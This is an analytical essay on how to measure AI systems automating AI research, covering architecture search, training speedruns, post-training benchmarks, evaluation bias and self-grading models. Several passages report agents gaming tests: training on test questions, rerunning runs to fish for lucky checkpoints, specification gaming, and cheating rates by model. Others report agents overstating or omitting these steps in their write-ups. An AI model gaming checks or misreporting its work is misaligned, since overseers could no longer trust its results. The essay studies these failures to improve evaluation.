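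Good programs are so rare in this space that random search does poorly compared with evolution. On a simple task, fitting a linear relationship, only one random program in ten million did better than a standard method, and evolution found such programs five times as efficiently. On harder tasks, random search found none. Evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the usual method for working out how to adjust a network's weights, but the researchers had restricted the operations in that experiment to those a simple network needs.

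With the wider set of operations, the best evolved program told two categories of CIFAR-10 pictures apart with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a simple two-layer network. But the 214 random networks averaged 97% on the harder task of sorting pictures into all ten categories. That difference roughly indicates how much the human-designed search space and training contributed. AutoML-Zero also retained some human design. Its programs had no loops and handled one example at a time, which ruled out some important techniques, and the researchers had to separate some of the evolved settings by hand.

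Random search is therefore a demanding control only where good designs are common. When language models write network code, the search space is open-ended and random code would hardly ever run, so beating random search would mean little. Fairer controls would be independent proposals from the same model, which Gideoni and colleagues used, or random combinations of parts that already work.

### ASI-Arch

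*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a group of language-model agents that propose network designs, write the code, train the networks and analyse the results. The agents looked for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles. The baseline was DeltaNet, a human design.

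| Stage | Networks |
|---|---|
| Tested with 20 million weights | 1,773 |
| Beat DeltaNet at that size | 1,350 |
| Chosen for tests with 340 million weights | about 150 |
| Accepted as state of the art | 105 |
| Trained with 1.3 billion weights | 5 |

The best of the five networks beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average, almost three times the lead of Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. Critics suspected that many of the designs had been accepted by luck, or that repeated selection had tuned them to the benchmarks. The larger tests partly support the second suspicion, because the five networks gained an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search but only 0.29 on six new ones.

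Differences this small are also poor predictors of which architectures developers will use. In the same test, Gated DeltaNet, another human design, scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet, mostly because of its lower score on one set of yes-or-no questions. Yet Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in its Qwen3-Next model, according to the blog post *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*.

Xu and colleagues found that the number of accepted designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and took this as a sign that more computing reliably brings more discoveries. But a search that learned nothing and had the same chance of success on every attempt would also produce linear growth. Three-quarters of the proposals beat DeltaNet in the first test, so passing it was not strong evidence of good judgment either.

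The equal-budget comparison was with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose search that also uses a language model. Each system had 120 attempts, and ASI-Arch's best results were better. However, 37% of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a valid design, compared with 8% of OpenEvolve's, so its best results came from about 45 networks and OpenEvolve's from about ten. The comparison is evidence that ASI-Arch writes working code more reliably, but it doesn't show how much its ideas improve on unguided ones.

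The 1.3-billion-weight networks all trained on the same amount of text, which favoured the new designs because they used more computation to process it. They trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. People had also given the agents knowledge from about 100 research papers. A language model traced the origin of each design idea and attributed 52% to those papers and 10% to original ideas from the agents.

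*ASI-Evolve*, from March 2026, also started from about 150 notes on 100 papers and reports a gain nearly three times Mamba2's. The two results are so similar that they may not be independent.

### The agent teams of 2026

Other researchers have found limits in the architectures that language models propose. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proposals often follow a narrow set of patterns from the training data. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), designs sampled from a language model improved quickly but soon levelled off, and a conventional search starting from that point improved them further. Weaker language models sometimes failed to build a usable search space.

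In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such a plateau by giving 16 GPT-6 Astra agents backgrounds in different sciences. The agents had 80 rounds to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a newer human design, and tested 63 networks with 150 million weights. Designs that needed more compute were trained on less text, so they lacked the advantage that ASI-Arch's networks had.

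The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a second, smaller memory for information that is useful for any query. This memory is updated first, and the main memory then corrects the remaining error. An agent had earlier tried the opposite order, which improved prediction but weakened reasoning and retrieval. Another agent noticed the trade-off and reversed the order. Blind search can't use a failure this way, so this is some evidence of research judgment.

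Liu and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the team for the same number of rounds. On a combined score where the baseline is zero, the full team reached 1.04. The weaker versions reached 0.76 when agents simply took turns, 0.56 without private memories and 0.54 without scientific backgrounds. The version without backgrounds found its best design in round 22 and never improved on it. Each version was run only once, so luck may explain part of the differences. The comparison also didn't include a version that made random proposals.

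With 1.3 billion weights, CFDN still beat Gated DeltaNet-2 and two other human designs in every category. This is better evidence than ASI-Arch's, because the budgets were fairer and the gains held on a type of test that the search had not used. But this CFDN model is only about 1/500 the size of DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model with 671 billion weights.

### How small tests mislead

CFDN's lead over Gated DeltaNet-2, in percentage points, changed considerably between tests:

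| Skill | Quick test, 150 million weights | Full test, 150 million weights | Full test, 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts planted in a text | +21.1 | +4.0 | +0.4 |
| Common-sense reasoning | +0.2 | −0.3 | +1.9 |

The quick retrieval test used fewer examples and easier scoring. Most of the lead disappeared when the researchers ran the full test on a network of the same size, and most of the rest disappeared in the larger network. On reasoning, the design did better at full size than the small test had suggested, so a laboratory that relied on small tests could also discard a design that would have helped at full size.

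Too little training can reverse a ranking as well. When Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS four times on CIFAR-10, the network with the lowest error after 100 passes through the data had the highest after 600. Rankings can also change by chance. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random networks twice, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the starting weights. The rank correlation between the two runs was 0.48, so about a quarter of all pairs of networks changed order. Changing the networks' depth had a similar effect, moving some by as many as 18 places.

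Reruns and larger tests therefore matter most for the winner of a long search, which the small test has likely overrated. Testing at two or three larger sizes is better than testing at one, because it can show whether the lead shrinks with size, as CFDN's did on retrieval. A shrinking lead may disappear before the model reaches full size.

### Evidence that AI does the designing

Li and Talwalkar suggest measuring a search method by how much more computing random search would need to match it. If an AI found a design in 80 trials and random search needed 400 to find one as good, the multiple would be five. Yoshimura and colleagues' software extracts reusable parts from existing code and rearranges them. Random rearrangements of those parts could serve as the control.

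A fair comparison between a language model and random search starts both from the same configuration. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026), a language model chose settings for small prediction models. Its first attempt was a fixed default configuration, which scored 88.7%, compared with 83.7% for random search. When random search started from the same default, the language model had lost its lead after five attempts and was 0.37 points behind after 12.

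A laboratory also has to separate the effect of new designs from that of better tuning. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) describes a simple way to do this. One agent can change both the network and its training settings, while a second agent with the same instructions and budget can change only the settings. The difference between their results is the new designs' contribution.

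Even a high multiple would show only that AI searches well within limits people chose. When Liu and colleagues scored their agents on language prediction alone, the agents found a network that was much better at one prediction test but worse at retrieval and reasoning. This stage would count as automated only if AI also chose the search space and the measure of success, and if its choices produced better models than people's choices did on the same budget.

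The most convincing evidence would be a leading model that uses an AI-proposed design and performs worse without it, followed by a successor that keeps the design. None of these papers reports such a case, though a company could be using AI designs without publishing them. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that works on self-improving systems, places agents that write and test their own underlying architectures in a later phase of its plans. It has already seen self-modifications pass benchmarks and then fail in deployment.

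## Tracking automation of training

AI can contribute to training in three ways. It can make existing code run faster without changing what the model learns, tune the recipe by adjusting settings and combining known techniques, or invent a new training method. Agents are now good at speeding up code, uneven at tuning and poor at inventing methods, so a single score for "training" would hide important differences. RSI Bench (Yi and Gosai) reports a similar pattern, in which agents made real progress on infrastructure and on post-training (the adjustments that follow the main phase of training) but barely improved the main phase itself.

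### From a faster part to a faster run

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its code-evolution system, AlphaEvolve, had cut the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by about 1%. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications, the main calculation in a neural network. This made one kernel, a low-level program that runs on the chip, 23% faster.

These two figures are enough to work out how much of the run the kernel took up. If a part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

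saving = p × (1 − 1/s).

With s = 1.23, the kernel takes about 19% less time. That saving is 1% of the whole run, so p is 0.01 ÷ 0.19, or roughly 5%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5% of Gemini's training time.

| Share of the run | Speedup of that part | Saving on the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 times | 0.9% |
| 5% | 52 times | 4.9% |
| 50% | 1.23 times | 9.3% |

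The 52 in the table is the speedup that Claude Mythos Preview achieved in Anthropic's test, which trains a small model on ordinary processors. Making half of a training run modestly faster would save more time than a large speedup to one small part.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so a small part of the self-improvement loop closed. But the 1% saving is a one-time gain, and the next search starts from the faster kernel. To sustain progress this way, AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding new savings of similar size.

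*An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports a similar result from 2026. TTT-Discover, which keeps training a model while it works on a problem, improved a kernel in the protein-structure program AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human versions. We can't calculate how much faster AlphaFold became without knowing the kernel's share of the running time.

AI can also save time by keeping training jobs running. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. People would normally have needed two to three days. Kernel tests don't measure savings like this, so a company should also record the total time and compute used from the start of a run to the finished model, including any lost to failures.

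### Two years of records on a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million weights, to a prediction error of 3.28 as quickly as possible. Official runs use eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The code for every record is public, which makes the contest an unusually good history of human progress to compare AI with.

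In April, METR (2026) classified the records by how original their ideas were and where the ideas came from.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7 times | Using a faster library for attention |
| Adapted with significant changes | 3.0 times | Borrowing connections from an image network |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6 times | The Muon optimizer |

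The three factors multiply to roughly the total. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Muon was a new optimizer that developers later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

This history partly supports an argument in Anthropic's essay that AI may not need brilliant ideas to speed up its own development, because most progress is incremental. By METR's count, ideas of shallow or moderate depth produced about 21 of the 31-fold speedup. But somebody had to invent the imported techniques. One record gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library. The switch was easy for the contributor but depended on sophisticated work by others. An AI that could only import and adapt techniques would soon need outside help, unless another part of the loop supplied new ones.

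Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of the four as deep, though one agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people do, especially since many recent human records look similar. The number of failed attempts and the amount of computing behind the four records are also unknown.

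*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns part of this history into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent gets the code for one record and has to reproduce the next improvement. It may also get hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description in the style of a research paper. Agents in 2025 struggled even with detailed hints. The benchmark tests whether agents can carry out known ideas, so a high score would not show that an agent could have thought of them.

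### What $10,000 buys at the frontier

For a harder test, METR (2026) started six agents from record 78 in July and let them look for improvements without being given any. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 H100 chips. METR then reran the winning programs many times, because small differences in training time can be noise.

Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress during their runs, but their final programs were no faster than the baseline.

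Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that costs roughly $2,500, so $10,000 of human labour would yield about 4%. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300.

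The horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human labour. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human labour instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also included chip costs for the agents but not for people, which makes the agents look less cost-effective than they are. Chips made up 70% to 90% of most agent budgets. METR expects that a more economical setup would lower the agents' costs without raising their best speedup much.

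An agent that beats a person on a small budget won't necessarily keep adding to its gains if it is run many times. METR compares agents to apple pickers who can reach only the low branches. With more time they can strip those branches, but they still can't reach the rest of the fruit. GPT-5.5 fits this description. It produced about 650 versions of the program, but most were rearrangements of a few settings.

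The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best agents' ideas, including a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 found by examining its own timing logs. But those ideas made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, which leaves speedups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. Some of the rest came from tricks that worked only for the contest's exact target error, such as freezing part of the network just before the error reached it. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

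### Closing a known gap

A month later, agents seemed to do far better on a related contest. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes 153 runs by 18 models, each on eight H200 chips and without internet access. The model being trained had the same size and target error, but runs were scored by the number of training steps instead of time. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

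| Agent's model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |

Much of the contrast with METR's 1.5% comes from the starting point. METR's agents had to improve on nearly two years of human work, while Prime Intellect's agents started 690 steps behind a result that people had already reached. Prime Intellect's agents had to find the improvements themselves, but improvements were certain to exist. Fable 5 is also a newer model than Opus 4.8, and its best run lasted almost nine days. After 24 hours, that run had closed only about 41% of the gap.

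There are two other reasons to interpret the test's results cautiously. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising, and two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart, or 8% of the gap, at the end of their first day. Also, fewer steps don't always mean less training time, since a more complicated optimizer can make each step slower.

Almost all the models found the same useful ideas, but the best models ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests and returned to failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Kimi K3 removed two changes from an earlier record once a later change had made them useless. But none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect can't tell whether this is because of the contest or the models.

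Agents did worse in a third test of the same kind. Prime Intellect reports that the AI company Intology gave agents 2.7 days on eight H100 chips, and they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. The three tests used different starting points, models and time limits, so a "share of human progress" means little unless the starting point is reported with it.

Image classifiers also have a speedrun, which is to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible on a single A100 chip. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 set a new record, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made shallow changes to the training schedule. Specification gaming means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose, and the risk of it is a reason to have a person inspect the winning code.

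### Autoresearch and post-training

In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs it for a few minutes, checks the result and tries again. Karpathy ran the agent on a training recipe that he had already tuned by hand. Over about two days, it tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together. These changes cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%.

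That is an average of about 0.6% for each successful change, with one success per 35 attempts. Karpathy said he had not found these changes himself, and the combined result makes it unlikely that all 20 were flukes. But showing how much the agent's judgment contributed would require a control with 700 random changes to the same settings. One person's recipe also probably had more easy gains left to find than the speedrun's 78th record did.

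PostTrainBench gives agents more freedom. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, an agent receives a small base model with one to four billion weights, which has been through only the main phase of training. The agent has ten hours on one H100 chip to improve the model by any method, with no starter code or human help. The final score averages results for four base models on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and answering medical questions.

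In the first results, reported in *ImportAI 449*, the base models averaged 7.5%. Opus 4.6, the best agent, raised this to 23.2%, about 36% of the way to the 51.1% scored by the versions that the models' developers had post-trained. Scores on OpenAI's shorter version, PostTrainBench Lite, aren't directly comparable with these.

The comparison with human developers is unfair to both sides. The developers could use far more than the agents' ten hours on one chip, but they were building general assistants, whereas each agent knew which test its model would take. Specialising in one test can produce a higher score than the developer's. In *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought one model to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for the developer's version. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained,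 so a score is only meaningful after someone has checked for both.

Post-training by AI has also moved beyond benchmarks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol post-trained Luna from a fairly underspecified prompt. This is more relevant to the self-improvement loop than a benchmark score because OpenAI released Luna. OpenAI could measure Sol's contribution by comparing Luna with a version that its engineers post-trained on the same budget.

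### Epoch AI's test of invention

In all these tests, agents can do well by applying methods they already know. The research group Epoch AI designed a test, InnovationEval, in which known methods should not be enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test's first results.

Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on the kind of problem solved by Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-developed method that neither model had seen. SDPO is a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave each model a strong existing method as a baseline and asked for a new technique that would beat this baseline. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. The models had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

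On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it also made training significantly slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time, and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which amounts to no useful improvement.

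Both agents' write-ups overstated these results. When progress stalled, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. If a score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true mean, even if the training method hasn't improved.

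The agents also described their mechanisms at length without making clear that these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Either way, a person has to check every result, so the agent saves less time than it was supposed to.

Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, came out before Epoch AI finished its analysis. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several bad results. Fable 5 also did worse than the original when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

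These later attempts are a weaker test of invention because a model can succeed by reproducing a memorized answer. Astra's higher score therefore doesn't show that it is more inventive than Sol. But if a model already has the method and still can't match the published result, then carrying out ideas is an obstacle too.

The test sets a high human standard, since SDPO worked well enough to publish and many human research projects don't get that far. To learn how a typical team compares, Epoch AI would need to give several teams the same starting point and budget. The results also cover only one method and two models that had not seen it. They are good evidence that these agents could not reliably invent a training method in mid-2026, but not enough to estimate how often the agents would succeed across many problems. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*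 points to the same weakness and names creativity and judgment as current limits.

### Equal compute, larger models and prior reading

The fall in Sol's result from 35% to 15% shows why an observer should ask for the **gain at equal compute**. If a new method needs twice the computing per step, the observer should compare it with the old method run for twice as many steps. A laboratory should also report how many experiments it took to find the method, because the search uses resources too.

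*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) applies this idea to the choice of experiments. On eight unpublished research tasks, the model decides what to try, and a fixed coding agent runs the experiments. A model that reaches the best human expert's score with half the compute gets a multiplier of two. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is evidence of skill at designing experiments, and it tempers Epoch AI's result. But Sherburn supplied the research problems, so the test doesn't measure how well a model chooses what to work on.

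The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have kept doubling every 14.6 months. Diminishing returns to compute could explain the difference. If each doubling of compute adds five points to an expert's score, a model that scores only five points higher than the expert at every budget would match the expert with half the compute. A company that wants to know how far its AI can take a problem needs the final score as well as the multiplier.

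Whether a method **still works at scale** needs a separate test, as with new architectures. Muon passed this test when developers adopted it for models thousands of times larger than the one in the speedrun, but the maintainer expected much of the agents' fine-tuning to be of little use elsewhere. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that efficiency gains from new algorithms have tended to grow with compute, so a small test can also understate how good a method is.

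**Novelty** is the hardest to measure because it depends on what was in the model's training data. METR found signs of this problem when it started agents from an older NanoGPT record, since their training data included later solutions. Blocking internet access doesn't help if the answer is already in the model's weights. The safest test uses a method published after the model's training data ends, as Epoch AI's did, but such a test is no longer valid for newer models trained on the paper.

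When an AI proposes a method on its own, the laboratory can look for the closest earlier method in the training data, tune it as well as the new one, and measure how much the new one adds. If Sol's gain came from earlier methods, this measure would be close to zero. Finding the closest earlier method takes expertise, and a language model asked to do it may misjudge what is new. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (Wiggers, 2026) introduces a benchmark of how reliably models make such judgments. A laboratory that uses a model as its judge should first test it this way, and have people examine any method that it calls new.

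## Tracking automation of evaluation

Evaluation determines which changes the next model inherits. If AI picks poor training data or designs a useless network, a good evaluation can still reject it, but if the evaluation is wrong, the bad change goes into the next model and later rounds build on it. Selecting the highest-scoring changes makes this worse, because it tends to favor changes whose scores overstate their value.

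### The best of 100 useless changes

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 changes to a training recipe, and none of them has any effect. Each score is pure noise around zero, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the 100 will look about 2.5 points better than the baseline. The illusion grows with the number of attempts:

| Useless changes tested | Average apparent gain of the best |
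|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

The laboratory can remove this selection bias by training the winner again with a new random seed and scoring it on new questions. The new noise is independent of the old, so a winner with no real advantage has an expected score of zero and about a 2% chance of reaching even two points. But the fresh test works only once. If the laboratory retests its top ten and keeps the best, it is selecting on noise again, and the new winner will look 1.5 points better than it is, on average.

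In practice some changes do help. Suppose the true effects also vary, with a standard deviation of half a point. Then

expected true gain = apparent gain × (variance of true effects) ÷ (variance of true effects + variance of noise).

The best of 100 now appears to gain 2.8 points but really gains 2.8 × 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or about 0.56. The gain is real, but the laboratory's records overstate it fivefold. After ten such rounds, the recorded gains would total 28 points and the real gains fewer than six. Comparing the latest recipe with the original on a test not used for selection would reveal this discrepancy.

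A laboratory can filter out more useless changes by setting a stricter threshold, but it then loses good ideas. If it keeps only changes that score at least two points, it rejects about 98% of the useless ones, but also 84% of those that truly improve the score by one point. Averaging 16 repeats reduces the noise to a quarter of a point. A threshold of half a point then rejects the same share of useless changes and only about 2% of the useful ones, but each change must be evaluated 16 times.

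Repeating a test doesn't help if the test has a consistent bias. Suppose an AI judge gives long answers one point they don't deserve, and ten of the 100 useless changes make answers longer. The change with the highest score will be one of those ten about 53% of the time, and it will get the extra point again in every retest with the same judge. To find this error, the laboratory needs a different kind of test or human judges.

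### What AI does in evaluation now

AI already grades answers, writes tests, checks experiments and suggests what to try next. Models grade work that has no single correct answer. They also look for rule-breaking, and in RSI Bench, Yi and Gosai had a model read every trial for it. DeepSeek's agent wrote programs to check the answers in its practice environments. When a program checks the result, a grading error is at least easy to reproduce.

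Automation is further along in checking experiments than in much of the engineering. Udinmwen's TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. These success rates on set tasks don't show how often OpenAI acts on an agent's verdict without human review.

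Choosing what to try next is harder. Sherburn found that a leading model could choose experiments well once someone had supplied the problem. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political economy, though that field is far from model training. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

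*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had a coding agent choose the question as well and carry it through to a revised paper. The agent did this repeatedly, without research input from people. The one or two sentences that set the area affected the kind of research it did. AI reviewers rated the papers favourably or borderline for a workshop, below main-conference standard, and low on novelty. Nobody had calibrated these reviewers against human decisions, so it is hard to know what "borderline" means here.

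### Models that grade themselves

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues at Meta tried having a model grade its own answers for training. They started with a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and a small set of human-written examples of answering and grading. The model then wrote several answers to each new prompt and graded them out of five. Training made the highest-graded answer more likely relative to the lowest-graded one. The updated model then repeated the process, again writing and grading the answers itself.

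Yuan and colleagues measured progress by how often another AI judge preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of these comparisons at the start, 15.4% after one round of self-graded training and 20.4% after two. Its rankings of answers also agreed slightly more with human rankings, so it seemed to be getting better at judging as well as writing. But its average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and AI judges often favour longer answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from the bias in the example above.

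The first method trained the model to write better answers but did not directly train it to grade better. Later in 2024, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* added a third role, in which the model compared its own judgments. It graded the same answer several times and trained on the judgments it preferred. Over four rounds, the share of comparisons won by a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, corrected for answer length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, or about four points a round.

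However, Huxiu notes that the judge of the judges drifted towards high scores. This is a serious fault in a loop that learns from differences between scores. A model can learn from a judge that gives a good answer 5 and a mediocre one 3, but not from one that has drifted to giving both 5, even though the average grade has gone up. A rising average grade is therefore no evidence of progress unless people regrade a fixed set of old answers to check that the standard has not moved.

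*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addressed a related problem. As the model improved, its best and worst answers became more alike, which weakened the training signal. The paper's method takes the worse answer in each pair from the original model and uses a more advanced version to help choose the better one. With this method, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights won 29.4% of comparisons, against 19.7% with ordinary self-rewarding. The method restores the contrast between answers, but the model still grades them.

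Hidden tests take some of that control away. According to Huxiu, they reduced cheating in the research agent AIDE but did not eliminate it. R-Quest applies the same principle by using a frozen copy of the original model to spot repeated problems, so the detector can't drift with the part it checks. Wen names the quality of feedback and independent validation among the central constraints on self-improvement, and the record since 2024 supports this.

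### Two questions and two rejections

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* provides the most detailed evidence on AI research judgment. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a tabular model no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional compute credits and full web access.

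The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken chip environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical fault they needed people to fix was a bug in the software that ran them. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

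Most of the agents' mistakes were in deciding which ideas to keep or drop. They dismissed their more ambitious hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, the same error that a strict threshold produces when the test is noisy. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents stuck with their poor choices and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

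The agents also had AI reviewers, which noticed many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents' own review system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. But it mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers the experts considered clear rejections, and it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave that recommendation too much weight, although the other tools disagreed.

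Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that AI can already judge research better than it can produce it, but they point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Agreement with experts can mislead in the same way on a larger sample. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. These figures imply that each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers. A reviewer that rejected every paper would therefore have disagreed with either committee no more often than the committees disagreed with each other. A useful test of an AI judge has to include plenty of good work and report how much of it the judge recognises as good.

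Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected the design. The agents had to submit a paper rather than simply report failure, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Still, the scores were low enough that mild bias is unlikely to explain them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, using different supporting software, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions. The result is good evidence about how mid-2026 agents handle open-ended questions, but weaker evidence about routine tuning, where the measure of success is already fixed. Nobody knows how much of a leading laboratory's progress depends on each kind of work.

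### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's ordinary work and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the study covered six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average.

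Despite the score of 65%, the work on every task would have needed revision or rejection if a person had submitted it. One mistake shows how much the lost points can matter. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models under test. A laboratory that acted on this conclusion would have rejected good models because of a faulty setup.

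Epoch AI graded newer models by hand in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. That gap is a good reason not to use a benchmark as a substitute for expert review.

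The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This matters for any laboratory that uses a model to choose between a model's proposal and a researcher's. In Anthropic's test of research judgment, for example, the judge was a copy of Claude. It usually chose the researcher's move when that move was strong, so it did not simply favour model output. But a modest bias could still have raised the models' scores, and measuring that effect would require blind grading by people.

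The models had less trouble with clearly defined tasks. Before publishing the October results, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks keeps a test difficult, but the average score then understates how much work AI has taken over, so observers should also count the removed tasks.

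### How often agents cheat

Noise and bias distort scores by accident, but an agent can also get a high score by exploiting the test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. The tracker counts an agent as cheating if it fools the scorer, meets a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should have respected.

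| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
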